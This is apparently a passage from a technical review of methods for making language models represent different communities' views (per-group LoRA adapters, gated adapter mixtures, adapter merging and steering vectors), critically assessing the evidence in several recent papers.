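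LoRA and full fine-tuning can score equally well but produce different models. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that adapters add prominent new directions, called intruder dimensions, to the weight matrices, while full fine-tuning does not. Adapters with nearly identical accuracy on the training task also behaved very differently outside it, depending on the learning rate and α. Two adapters could therefore fit a group's answers to familiar questions equally well but give different answers on a new topic.

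Adapters usually disturb the base model's other abilities less than full fine-tuning does. After instruction fine-tuning on code, Llama-2-7B averaged 41.4 percent on tests of common sense and school science with full fine-tuning and 50.9 percent with a rank-64 adapter. But much of this advantage may come from the choice of learning rate. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning at a lower rate also learns less and forgets less, and that some fully fine-tuned version always learned more and forgot less than LoRA. The published comparison includes GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so the result may not carry over to current models.

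Forgetting only harms a coding assistant. A community module is a harder case because it should lose the base model's opinions and cautious tone. An adapter that stays close to the base model keeps its general knowledge, which is useful, but may also keep its opinions and tone.

Biderman and colleagues generated 50 solutions to each coding problem and counted how many were different. Adapters reduced the number compared with the base model, but by less than full fine-tuning did. The count treats any difference in the text as a new solution, so it is only a rough guide to how well adapters would preserve disagreements within a group.

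### Whether a group's views fit in an adapter

A rough calculation suggests that adapters are seldom too small to store a group's data. Thinking Machines cites earlier research in which neural networks stored about 2 bits per weight, and estimates that typical training text contains about 1 bit per token. OpinionGPT's largest groups have 20,000 replies of at most 75 words, or perhaps 2 million tokens. That makes 2 million bits, or 8 million if forum chat is four times less predictable than typical text. A rank-8 adapter on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has over 20 million weights, so it could store more than 40 million bits. Survey percentages and ratings contain even less information than the replies.

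Most group data therefore resembles instruction fine-tuning data more than continued pretraining data. The exceptions are large news archives and data from communities whose language or tradition barely appears in the base model's original training data. Ordinary models may well represent these communities worst. An adapter for such a community would have to supply knowledge as well as a point of view, and low rank would probably reduce quality more than it does for other groups.

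Log loss, the measure behind the favourable results, also barely rises when an adapter underrepresents minority views. Suppose one comment in ten opposes a policy, but an adapter produces opposing comments only one time in twenty. The extra loss is about 0.03 bits per comment, or 0.0003 bits per token for a 100-token comment. Typical total loss is about 1 bit per token, so an adapter could halve the share of opposing comments and still appear to match full fine-tuning.

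The learning rate may matter more than the rank. Biderman and colleagues found that the best rates for instruction fine-tuning with LoRA often lay between 0.00005 and 0.0005. Haller and colleagues used 0.0003 and went through their data three times, while Feng and colleagues used 0.000001 and went through theirs once. With Adam, the usual training algorithm, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, so at 0.000001 a number in *B* that starts at zero would reach at most about 0.001 after a thousand steps. Feng and colleagues' adapters may have been too close to zero to express six different outlooks, which would explain why their comments were so alike. Retraining them at a higher rate would test this and take little compute.

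Haller and colleagues came closest to comparing group adapters with full fine-tuning. They first fully fine-tuned one 7B Llama model on all the groups, with a different prompt for each, then switched to a separate adapter for each group on the 13B Llama 2. They report that the adapters captured the groups more precisely and that the answers overlapped less. But this was their impression from reading outputs, and the switch also changed the base model and replaced one shared model with separate ones. Neither they nor Feng and colleagues report training a full model for each group on the same data as its adapter, so their results cannot show how much less accurately a model captures a group because of low rank alone.

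### Reddit adapters against persona prompts

Williams and colleagues tested much more thoroughly what such adapters produce. They compared a later version of OpinionGPT, built on Phi-3 Mini, a model with under 4 billion weights, with two baselines. One was Phi-3 Mini without any steering, and the other was Phi-3 Mini with a persona prompt, such as an instruction to answer as a person born and raised in Germany. Ten of the eleven adapters had a counterpart in the World Values Survey. The one for teenagers did not, because the survey covers only adults.

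Each version answered 193 survey questions 500 times. The researchers reversed the order of the options in half the samples, since small models tend to favour certain positions in a list. They compared the distribution of each version's answers with that of the matching respondents, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the greatest possible distance.

On single questions, the adapters came closer than the persona prompts for all but two of the ten groups. The advantage was small, with an average distance of 0.198 for the adapters and 0.219 for the prompts, but it held at all five temperatures the researchers tried. The adapters for Middle Eastern people and old people did less well than others, perhaps because those groups are scarce on Reddit.

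Persona prompts showed less disagreement within groups than the survey did, while the adapters often showed more. Out of 1,930 combinations of group and question, the prompts produced the same answer all 500 times in 98 cases, compared with 25 for the adapters. Every version, including the adapters, understated disagreement among liberals and among conservatives, the groups for which stereotyping would probably matter most.

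Some of the adapters' extra disagreement is an artefact of the order of the options. Reversing the options moved the average answer of the adapter for old people by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mixing two sets of answers that far apart adds at least 0.02 to the variance, and the average variance across the adapters was 0.109. Up to a fifth of the apparent disagreement among old people may therefore come from option order. Reversing the options also shifted the answers from persona prompts, by 0.17 to 0.23, so Williams and colleagues attribute the problem to the base model.

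Coherence across questions was poor for both methods. The researchers compared each method's correlations across groups with the human ones, both for single questions and for questions combined into 12 topics. As benchmarks, they compared the human pattern with shuffled data, and one random half of the survey sample with the other.

| Match with the human pattern | Adapters | Persona prompts | Shuffled data | Two human halves |
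|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (1 is perfect) | 0.090 | 0.158 | −0.004 | 0.999 |
| Topics (1 is perfect) | −0.018 | 0.240 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

At the level of topics, the adapters did no better than shuffled data. The persona prompts recovered a little of the pattern, but not nearly enough to rely on. On a second measure, the average error in the strength of the correlations, the adapters were slightly better on questions (0.638 against 0.679, where lower is better) but slightly worse on topics (0.718 against 0.676).

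Williams and colleagues suggest that separate adapters diverge because each is trained on its own data and nothing keeps them consistent with one another. Persona prompts, in contrast, all use one unchanged model, which already contains some information about how Germans and Americans differ across many issues. This explanation is plausible, but it would be awkward for the whole approach, because separate training was supposed to keep groups distinct.

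But the study does not test this explanation, and others also fit the results. An adapter may have picked up a forum's manner along with its members' opinions. If one forum's users agree with almost anything, its adapter's average will be high on every question that offers agreement, and unrelated questions will appear correlated. The adapters also gave more unusable answers, between 5.5 and 14.4 percent depending on the group, compared with 5.1 to 6.2 percent for the persona prompts. Noise that varies by group can distort comparisons even if the underlying opinions are accurate. A fairer test of drift would train one shared adapter on all the forums, with a label for each group, and check whether the pattern improved.

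Ten groups are also very few for this kind of analysis. Two unrelated lists of ten numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.33, positive or negative. The near-perfect match between two halves of the survey shows that sampling other respondents would change little, but choosing ten other groups might change a lot. The groups overlap heavily too. A right-leaning, sixty-year-old American man belongs to four of them. Averaged across all the surveyed countries, men and women will give similar answers to most questions, so much of the human pattern probably reflects differences between regions.

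The results also come from one small model and one set of English-language Reddit data. I think they are good evidence that matching answers to single questions does not guarantee a coherent outlook, and weaker evidence that adapters are worse than prompts at producing one.

### Adapters trained on a group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained adapters on what different groups approve of. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, on scales such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the same responses 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did.

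The researchers then used LoRA and DPO to train a separate version of a model on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings for each group in a comparison. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion weights. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 percent of the time.

| Ratings compared | Quality scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
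| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences are statistically significant, so a group's ratings do affect the model, but the effect is small. In a related experiment, training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training. The difference between the women's and the men's versions is about a seventh of that. Most of the change from training was apparently common to both sexes, though the comparison is loose because the group versions were trained on less data.

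The scores are also weak evidence of how well each model suits the group whose ratings trained it. Conservative and Black participants gave the original responses higher marks for emotional awareness, yet GPT-4o-mini gave lower marks to the models trained on their ratings. Generous ratings may leave less contrast between good and bad responses for training to use. GPT-4o-mini may also score emotional awareness by different standards than these participants do.

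Members of the same group disagreed a good deal about toxicity. Agreement within each group ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Ali and colleagues tried several ways of handling disagreement across the whole sample. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, majority voting by 0.158 and using only unanimous cases by 0.039. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information. That may be right, but raters disagreed in about 85 percent of cases, so training on only the unanimous ones used far fewer examples.

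A model trained on every rating may still not show the disagreement among raters. Ali and colleagues generated responses at temperature zero, which gives one fixed answer to each prompt, so they could not measure the spread of a model's answers. They also did not ask participants whether they preferred the version trained on their own group's ratings, which would have been the most direct test of fidelity.

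## Mixtures of adapters with a learned gate

With one adapter per group, a developer needs enough data to train each adapter separately, and one group's data can't help another group. A gated mixture instead trains a pool of adapters, called experts, on all the groups together. A small trained function, the gate, sets how much each expert contributes to an answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUMA*, applied this design to cultural differences, using two base models of about 8 billion weights. They also offer a proof that one shared set of weights must average conflicting groups.

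### From a profile to an answer

Their system, CuMA, starts from a profile of a person's country, religion, age and similar attributes. It writes the profile as a sentence, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". An embedding model then converts the sentence into *e*, a vector of 1,024 numbers that reflects its meaning. The embedding model stays frozen, so descriptions of similar people start out with similar vectors.

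The gate then joins *e* to the hidden state *h* of the current token and computes a score *s*ᵢ for each of eight experts. It keeps the two highest scores and converts them into weights that sum to 1:

*g*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ), with *j* running over the two chosen experts.

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The layer's output is the base model's output plus the weighted updates of the two experts:

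*h*′ = *W*₀*h* + Σ *g*ᵢ*B*ᵢ*A*ᵢ*h*

The other six experts contribute nothing to that step. CuMA adapts two attention matrices in every layer, and the gate selects a pair of experts separately for each token, so a single answer draws on many different pairs.

Gates of this kind can easily fall into using only a few experts. An expert that happens to do slightly better early in training receives more examples, improves faster and then attracts still more. Sun and colleagues counter this with a load-balancing loss:

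*L* = *N* Σ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the share of all selections that go to expert *i*, and *P*ᵢ is the average probability the gate gives it. If the gate uses all eight experts equally, *L* is 1. If it always picks the same two with equal probability, *L* is 4. Training adds 0.01 times *L* to the main loss, which mildly pushes the gate toward using the experts evenly. The formula does not depend on whose answers the experts are learning, so it does not prevent a region that supplies half the training examples from shaping half the pool.

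### Experts belong to no single community

Sun and colleagues trained the eight experts on data from people in 65 countries and did not assign any expert to a country, religion or age group. The gate may select the same expert for a Thai Buddhist and a Polish Catholic in one layer and different experts in the next. The model represents a group's views only through the weights the gate gives to the shared adapters.

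This gives up some of the independence that separate community models were meant to provide. A developer cannot delete or retrain one community's module, because no community has its own, and new data from one group changes experts that other groups also use. But the gate can compute scores for any profile, so a developer can add a group without any training. Joint training might also improve coherence across questions, which separate Reddit adapters reproduced poorly. Sun and colleagues scored each question on its own, so their results do not show whether joint training improves coherence.

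Sun and colleagues present evidence that the gate learned which cultures resemble each other. They averaged the gate weights for each country and plotted countries with similar weights close together. Countries in the African-Islamic and Confucian regions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, a standard chart of national values, formed clusters. But the embedding model already gives similar vectors to similar descriptions, and even an untrained gate would tend to turn similar vectors into similar weights. Sun and colleagues do not include a plot from an untrained gate, which would show how much of the pattern came from learning.

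They also measured how often different groups activate the same experts for the same query. The overlap was 76.4 percent on mathematics problems, where groups need the same answer, and 18.2 percent on survey questions. This difference suggests that the gate responds to the type of question. However, the overlap on survey questions is close to chance. If two groups each drew two of the eight experts at random, they would share on average 25 percent of their selections, or 18 percent of all the experts that either group used. Similar groups could still have high overlap and different groups low overlap, but the average alone cannot show whether they do.

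### The argument that shared weights must average

Sun and colleagues call averaging "mean collapse" and argue for it in six steps.

1. People's values form separate clusters. The squared distance between two groups' centres, measured relative to the spread within the groups, is far larger than the number of dimensions in the model's hidden state.
2. An ordinary model has one set of weights for all groups, and training makes the observed answers as probable as possible.
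3. Such a model behaves like a single bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with one centre.
4. The best centre for that curve is the average of all the data. If groups with population shares π₁ and π₂ have centres μ₁ and μ₂, the model's centre is π₁μ₁ + π₂μ₂.
5. When the clusters are far apart, almost nobody holds the average view. For two equal groups whose centres are δ standard deviations apart, the average position is about 2exp(−δ²/8) times as common as a position at either group's centre. At δ = 6, that is 2 percent.
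6. A gate that sends each group to its own experts lets each expert settle on that group's centre.

Step 4 is mathematically correct because the mean minimizes the average squared distance to the data. The assumption in step 3 is wrong because a language model assigns a separate probability to each possible answer, so its distribution can have several peaks. Suppose half of all respondents strongly agree with a statement and half strongly disagree. A bell curve fitted to their answers centres on "neutral", which nobody chose. A language model can assign 50 percent to each extreme and zero to "neutral".

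A language model with no information about the group would still give the same 50/50 split to everyone, so averaging can happen without a bell curve. But the argument also leaves out the prompt. In their appendix, Sun and colleagues first write the ordinary model's output as depending on the group, then replace it with a bell curve with the same centre for every group. If the prompt names the group, training can reward a different distribution for each one. In the earlier two-group example, a model with enough capacity would achieve its lowest loss by answering 80 percent for one group and 20 percent for the other, matching their actual support. Sun and colleagues' survey prompt contains the full profile, so the ordinary models they tested apparently had this information.

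The claim about clusters in step 1 also needs evidence, and they don't report measuring it. In the American survey data discussed earlier, political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles. If membership in one of two equal-sized groups explained that much, the groups' centres would be only about two thirds of a standard deviation apart. Two bell curves of equal width merge into a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, so the average position on such a question would be the most common one. Countries may differ far more on religion, and distances inside a model need not match distances between survey answers.

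A weaker version of the argument is plausible. Training on different groups may push the same weights in opposite directions, and a small adapter may lack the capacity to fit all the groups even when the prompt names the group. Sun and colleagues could have tested this directly by comparing the weight changes that different groups' examples produce during training, but they report only the finished models' scores.

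### Results on WorldValuesBench

The main test uses WorldValuesBench, which turns the World Values Survey into multiple-choice questions. The model must predict a person's answer from their profile. Sun and colleagues sampled 500,000 examples and set aside about one in eleven for testing. They report accuracy and the earth mover's distance from the human answers. HydraLoRA, one of their baselines, is also a mixture of adapters, but its gate receives only the hidden state.

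| Method | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B distance | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.42% | 0.397 | 31.68% | 0.385 |
| Persona prompt | 37.06% | 0.311 | 34.92% | 0.286 |
| One shared adapter, rank 64 | 34.30% | 0.254 | 40.06% | 0.270 |
| Full fine-tuning | 45.25% | 0.221 | 45.54% | 0.223 |
| HydraLoRA | 46.50% | 0.235 | 45.36% | 0.279 |
| CuMA, rank 8 | 48.90% | 0.190 | 49.02% | 0.198 |
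| CuMA, rank 64 | 50.46% | 0.187 | 50.64% | 0.188 |

CuMA scored best on both measures with both base models. On Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning had the next-best distance, at 0.223. The improvement was smaller for less common answers. On macro-F1, which gives every answer option equal weight however rare it is, the rank-64 version scored 32.5 with Llama, compared with 30.5 for full fine-tuning. The rank-8 version had the same macro-F1 as full fine-tuning, although it was 3.65 points more accurate.

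The single shared adapter did worse than a persona prompt on Llama, which suggests that it was undertrained. Sun and colleagues report learning rates of 0.000005 for Llama and 0.00002 for Qwen, and they mention no separate rates for the baselines. Both rates are below the range that Biderman and colleagues usually found best for instruction fine-tuning with adapters. CuMA's experts trained at the same low rates, so the rates cannot explain the whole difference between CuMA and the shared adapter. Still, the shared adapter's result is weak evidence that shared weights average groups together, because the adapter may have been undertrained.

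CuMA's overall distance of 0.188 is also hard to reconcile with its regional results. Across nine cultural clusters, its distance ranged from 0.197 for English-speaking countries to 0.281 for Central Asia, and no weighted average of those nine numbers could be as low as 0.188. Sun and colleagues may have pooled the answers before measuring the distance, in which case errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. A pooled distance can be low even when a model blurs the differences between regions, so the regional distances are a better guide to fidelity.

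CuMA also did well on profiles missing from its training data, with an accuracy of 48.10 percent on Qwen3-8B, compared with 36.24 percent for HydraLoRA and 32.40 percent for the shared adapter. These profiles were new combinations of attributes such as age, sex and education within countries that the training data did cover. The test therefore shows that CuMA can handle new combinations of familiar attributes, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar cultures. The competing methods lost 8 to 15 points, a surprisingly large drop for such a modest change. One that trains prompt vectors fell from 45.04 to 30.50 percent, below the untrained base model. Sun and colleagues did not include full fine-tuning, the strongest of the ordinary methods, in this comparison.

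CuMA's free-text tests used two collections of conversations, Community Alignment and PRISM. With Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o judged CuMA's responses better suited to the user's profile than the base model's in 78.2 percent of cases on Community Alignment and 76.8 percent on PRISM. HydraLoRA reached 73.6 and 70.4 percent. All these systems had been trained with the same kind of GPT-4o judgment as the reward, which inflates the percentages but not necessarily the gap between CuMA and HydraLoRA. Five human experts gave CuMA a 74 percent win rate on a sample of 100. They checked each response against a profile of the target culture drawn from the World Values Survey, so a response that stereotyped the culture could easily pass.

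### What produces the improvement

Sun and colleagues removed parts of CuMA one at a time and retested it on Qwen3-8B.

| Version | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.64% | 0.188 |
| All eight experts used at once | 48.08% | 0.227 |
| No profile in the gate | 47.08% | 0.197 |
| No profile in the gate and no load balancing | 45.26% | 0.266 |
| No profile in the prompt | 44.26% | 0.306 |

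Much of CuMA's fidelity comes from an ordinary description of the person in the prompt. Removing the profile from the prompt lowered accuracy by 6.38 points, while removing it from the gate lowered accuracy by 3.56. Removing it from the prompt also worsened distance about thirteen times as much as removing it from the gate. Sun and colleagues label the version without a profile in the prompt "without semantic routing", which obscures the comparison.

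The gate could also get information about the group from the prompt, because the profile comes before the question and the model's hidden states at the question carry information about it. Removing the profile vector from the gate only removes the most direct source. For the same reason, HydraLoRA's gate may also have had information about the group.

In CuMA, load balancing affected distance more than the profile vector did. Removing the profile from the gate raised the distance by 0.009, and then removing the balancing loss as well raised it by a further 0.069. Some of CuMA's success may come from using its eight experts well, regardless of which people are routed to which expert.

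Using all eight experts at once reduced CuMA's accuracy by 2.56 points, but this version still beat full fine-tuning by 2.54 points, about half of CuMA's full advantage. Sun and colleagues regard it as equivalent to an ordinary model with shared weights and conclude that strict separation is essential. Strict selection does help, but the model evidently keeps most of the differences between groups without it.

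Raising the rank from 8 to 64 makes each adapter eight times larger, but the trained weights grow only from 1.53 to 4.15 percent of the base model's size because the gates don't grow with rank. According to the appendix, each gate is a two-layer network with an inner width of 256. A separate gate for each adapted matrix would add about 1.2 percent of the base model's size at either rank, while the adapters add about 0.4 percent at rank 8 and 3 percent at rank 64. In the smaller version, three quarters of the trained weights are in the gates.

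Sun and colleagues never trained a separate adapter for each group as a comparison, though such adapters would have been small. Nine rank-64 adapters, one for each cultural cluster, would total about 3.4 percent of the base model's size, and 65 rank-8 adapters, one for each country, about 3 percent. Either set would be smaller than the full version of CuMA and would need no learned gate. Without this comparison, the experiments cannot show that a gated pool keeps views at least as distinct as separate adapters do.

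Sun and colleagues also count it as a success that the entropy of answers fell from about 1.38 with ordinary adapters to 1.17 with CuMA, which they describe as more decisive alignment with each profile. Lower entropy is an improvement only if the ordinary adapters overstated disagreement, and they do not report the entropy of the human answers. CuMA's lower earth mover's distance is some evidence that it did not simply predict the most common answer every time. Their other sign of diversity is a rise in Distinct-2 from about 0.45 to 0.52, but Distinct-2 measures variety in wording.

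The mixture slows the model down. The rank-8 version took 124.5 milliseconds to produce its first token on Qwen3-8B, compared with 45.5 for a single adapter, and then generated 34.8 tokens per second instead of 44.2.

### Gating by values instead of groups

A gate can also take a list of values as input, without information about who holds them. *V-RoLoRA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents each request as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every value the response should express. One test used ten basic values from psychology, such as security and tradition, and another used six moral foundations, such as care and loyalty. The gate multiplies this row by a fixed random matrix and then by a trained one to give every expert in the pool a weight. Unlike CuMA's gate, it does not use the hidden state and keeps the same weights for the whole response.

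To represent a community with this system, someone must first decide which values the community holds and list them. Two communities with the same list would get the same module, even if they ranked the values differently, because the list does not record how much each value matters.

Wang and colleagues trained the system on example responses, then used reinforcement learning to reward responses in which a small classifier detected the requested values. They used the same classifier to score the final results with two versions of F1, a measure that penalises both missing and unrequested values. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so common values affect the score more, while macro-F1 counts each value equally.

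| Test and base model | Micro-F1, V-RoLoRA | Micro-F1, best rival | Macro-F1, V-RoLoRA | Macro-F1, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic values, Qwen3-8B | 0.548 | 0.508 | 0.445 | 0.450 |
| Basic values, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.334 | 0.454 |
| Moral foundations, Qwen3-8B | 0.445 | 0.467 | 0.370 | 0.434 |
| Moral foundations, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.481 | 0.436 | 0.352 | 0.414 |

V-RoLoRA had the best micro-F1 in three of the four tests but was beaten on macro-F1 in all of them, because it expressed common values more reliably and rare ones less reliably. Wang and colleagues compared the combinations they had requested with those the classifier found, and saw that many different requests had produced the same few common combinations. The gate was supposed to prevent this kind of averaging. They blame the classifier, which had seen few examples of rare combinations and so rewarded common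 ones too generously. The same classifier identified the combinations used in the comparison, so some of the apparent averaging may be classifier error.

Prompting worked better than V-RoLoRA on combinations absent from training. The overlap between requested and detected values was 0.375 for prompting and 0.327 for V-RoLoRA on the basic values, with a similar gap on the moral foundations. A base model can already interpret an unusual combination described in words to some extent, but a gate has to extrapolate from the combinations in its training data.

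The mixture itself contributed little. Replacing the pool of experts with a single adapter lowered micro-F1 on the basic values from 0.548 to 0.523 with Qwen and from 0.529 to 0.524 with Llama, but raised macro-F1 with both. V-RoLoRA's advantage over an ordinary adapter was clearer in human evaluation, where three annotators with training in psychology or related fields preferred V-RoLoRA's responses in 65 percent of comparisons and the adapter's in 27 percent. Against MOELoRA, the most similar rival mixture, they preferred V-RoLoRA in 38 percent of comparisons and MOELoRA in 30 percent, with the rest tied.

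### Merging adapters

Because V-RoLoRA's gate weights stay fixed throughout a response, its experts add up to a single change in the base model's weights. A developer could compute this change once for each list of values and store it. Model merging does the same thing without a gate. The developer chooses the weights λᵢ and combines existing adapters into one:

Δ*W* = Σ λᵢ*B*ᵢ*A*ᵢ

Averaging the *A* matrices and the *B* matrices separately and then multiplying the averages gives a different result from multiplying each adapter's matrices first and then averaging the products. The first method introduces terms such as *B*₁*A*₂, which mix one adapter's input patterns with another's output directions. The second avoids these terms, but combining several rank-8 adapters this way can produce a rank well above 8, so the merged adapter may need more space or some compression.

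Merging adapters' weights can also average the groups' views. Suppose 60 percent of group A favour a policy, 30 percent are unsure and 10 percent oppose it, while the figures for group B are 10, 30 and 60 percent. When the changes to the weights are small, a merged model roughly averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the two adapters assign to each answer. Merging the adapters in equal proportions would give 31 percent in favour, 38 percent unsure and 31 percent opposed. "Unsure" becomes the most likely answer, although it is not the most common answer in either group. Averaging the two models' answer distributions, as Feng and colleagues did with their community models, would give 35, 30 and 35 percent.

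Merging can weaken an adapter's effect even when the adapters don't conflict. If group A's adapter raises support for a policy from 50 to 80 percent and group B's adapter doesn't affect it, an equal merge would give about 67 percent by the same approximation. Adding both adapters at full strength would keep the 80 percent. Merging works best for adapters that change different things, and worst for those that push the same answer in opposite directions, as the adapters of opposed communities would.

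*Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) credits *Rewarded Soups* and *Personalized Soups*, both from 2023, with first using merging to balance several preferences in language models. In these systems, a user who wants equal amounts of helpfulness and humour gets an equal blend of the weights trained for each. Li and colleagues argue that these linear blends can fall short of a model trained directly for the user's mix of preferences, especially when the preferences have roughly equal weight.

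HoE builds its experts from models already fine-tuned for single objectives. It subtracts the base model's weights from each and compresses the difference into an adapter. It also merges the differences in chosen proportions, such as half and half, to create experts for preferences between those objectives. Small gates, each trained for one mix of preferences, then combine the adapters token by token. For a new user, HoE finds the stored preferences closest to the user's and blends the corresponding experts and gates.

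HoE beat Rewarded Soups at every mix of preferences in all seven two-objective tests. Adding one merged expert improved results near its own mix, but the benefit shrank quickly away from that mix. This supports the criticism of linear blending, at least for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored by automatic reward models.

Objectives such as helpfulness and humour differ from communities because one response can satisfy both objectives. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks what to tell a friend who wears heavy makeup. With a mixed preference, HoE suggests saying that she looks beautiful without it. The helpfulness expert has the most influence on the opening words, and the harmlessness and humour experts have more influence on the rest. The result seems a reasonable compromise. If the experts stood for opposing communities, the same process would combine several groups'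 views into a sentence that might represent none of them.

The merging methods that Li and colleagues draw on strengthen changes that help every objective and suppress those that conflict. For adapters that represent communities, the conflicting changes may encode the views that distinguish one community from another. When adapters change a weight in opposite directions, TIES, a well-known method of this kind, keeps the direction with the greater total size. If it merged the adapters of a large, well-documented community and a small one, it could discard much of what the small community's adapter had learned.

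*Congressional AI* (Ramji, 2024), an undergraduate thesis, comes closest to proposing a mixture in which each expert represents a community. A developer would train one adapter on each group's preferences, then add a gate. The gate would send a question about a particular group to that group's adapter and use all the adapters for a general question. Ramji suggests retrieval as an alternative to the gate that needs fewer resources. The system would find the adapters whose training examples most resemble the query, then merge those adapters or combine their responses.

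The thesis does not test any of this on groups. Ramji trained ten adapters for tasks such as summarisation and dialogue on T5-3B, an older 3-billion-weight model, and scored each one separately on a broad knowledge test. The results illustrate one risk of blending. On questions about jurisprudence, the best adapter raised the base model's score by 3 percent, but the next two lowered it by 9 and 12 percent. Ramji concludes that using only the best adapter would be safer for these questions, and expects merging all ten to cause interference.

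Preparing the merged adapters in advance would also use up much of the storage savings. Ramji calculates that 18 adapters can form 816 groups of three. Each merged adapter would be 0.1 percent of the base model's size, so all 816 would take up about 82 percent as much space as the base model.

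## Steering vectors for values and groups

A steering vector changes less of the model than an adapter. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds one fixed direction to the hidden state as the model generates text. Most of the vectors discussed below represent a value such as fairness, a character trait or a writing style. Only a few represent a group of people, and success in steering toward values, traits or styles does not guarantee success with groups.

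### Making and applying a vector

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, built vectors for four values that come up in discussions of climate change: factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. They took 1,255 climate questions from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. For each value, they ran every question through the model twice, once with a persona prompt that stressed the value and once with a neutral prompt. They recorded the hidden states at one layer and averaged the differences:

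*d* = (1/*n*) Σ (*h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁰)

Here *h*ᵢ⁺ is the hidden state for question *i* under the persona prompt, *h*ᵢ⁰ is the same under the neutral prompt, and *n* is the number of questions. Both runs use the same question, so its topic mostly cancels and the average effect of the persona remains. The researchers then rescaled *d* to length 1.

To steer the model, they added the vector to the hidden state at the chosen layer during writing:

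*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

The number α sets the strength of the steering. For Llama-3.2-3B, the vector is added at layer 14 with α = 26, which makes the addition about 15 percent as long as the hidden state. A much smaller α has no measurable effect, and a much larger one can make the text incoherent.

There are other ways to get a direction from the same data, such as training a classifier to tell the two sets of hidden states apart and using its weights. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) prove that the mean difference is the single vector that moves hidden states in one set onto their partners in the other with the smallest average squared error. In their multiple-choice tests of a 7B Llama chat model, the mean difference was also the most accurate method on all seven behaviours. On corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), it reached 90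 percent and the classifier 82 percent. The proof concerns only hidden states, and a shift that is best on average can still be wrong for many individual questions.

A vector is also less selective than an adapter. An adapter adds *BAx*, which depends on the input *x*, so it can respond to one topic and ignore another, while a vector adds the same α*d* for every question. Later layers may respond to that addition differently depending on the question, but the vector itself doesn't specify when it should apply. If a community defends free speech for newspapers but not for anonymous forums, the distinction has to come from the base model.

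### Personas, preferences and scenarios

A vector taken from persona prompts contains only what the model already associates with the persona. The prompts run on the same frozen weights, and the calculation uses no text written by members of the group, so the vector lacks the community information that separate models were meant to add. If the model associates rural voters with opposition to wind farms, a rural-voter vector will push its answers toward opposition, even if most rural voters in the region support wind farms. Averaging over a thousand questions removes random noise but not this error, which is the same each time.

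The natural reply is that nothing forces developers to use personas. BiPO, a method that Cao and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the vector on pairs of responses instead. Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *SYNC*, use it and describe how it works. The model's weights stay frozen, and the numbers in the vector are the only thing that training changes. For each prompt there is a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected one *y*⁻, and training minimises

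−log σ( β log [π_d(*y*⁺) / π(*y*⁺)] − β log [π_d(*y*⁻) / π(*y*⁻)] )

where π is the probability the unsteered model gives a response, π_d is the probability with the vector added, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the vector may move the model. This is the DPO objective used to train adapters on ratings, applied to a single vector. In some batches, training subtracts the vector and swaps the two responses, so that the finished vector works in both directions.

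If members of a community choose the preferred responses, the vector can encode information about them that the model lacked. This answers the objection in principle, but Ali and colleagues found only small differences between adapters trained on the ratings of men and women or of liberals and conservatives, and a vector has far less capacity than an adapter to encode such differences. The two-way training also suits groups poorly, because subtracting a conservative vector should produce the responses that conservatives reject, which may not be what liberals believe. Wicaksana and colleagues trained their BiPO vectors on character traits such as sycophancy, so their experiments do not test the method on groups.

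*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) derives its vectors from a third source of data, pairs of texts that describe the same situation but end in opposite choices. Each vector is the mean difference between the two sets of hidden states. The method uses no persona and doesn't rely on a group's name, since the model only has to process a stated choice. However, the vector represents a cultural value, so someone still has to decide where a particular country lies along it.

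### How steering toward one value moves others

Vectors for different values often point in similar directions, so steering a model toward one value also steers it partly toward the others. Pan and colleagues call this unwanted effect spillover.

Suppose two steering vectors *d*₁ and *d*₂ have length 1 and an inner product of 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees). Adding *d*₁ alone moves the hidden state by 1 along *d*₁ and by 0.7 along *d*₂, even if only the first value was intended. Raising the strength doesn't help, because it multiplies both numbers equally.

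The remedy is to subtract some of the second vector. Pan and colleagues collect the inner products in a table called the Gram matrix:

G = [ 1, 0.7 ; 0.7, 1 ]

Let **w** be the list of movements requested, here (1, 0). The coefficients that produce exactly those movements are G⁻¹**w**:

α₁ = 1 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 1.96 and α₂ = −0.7 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ −1.37

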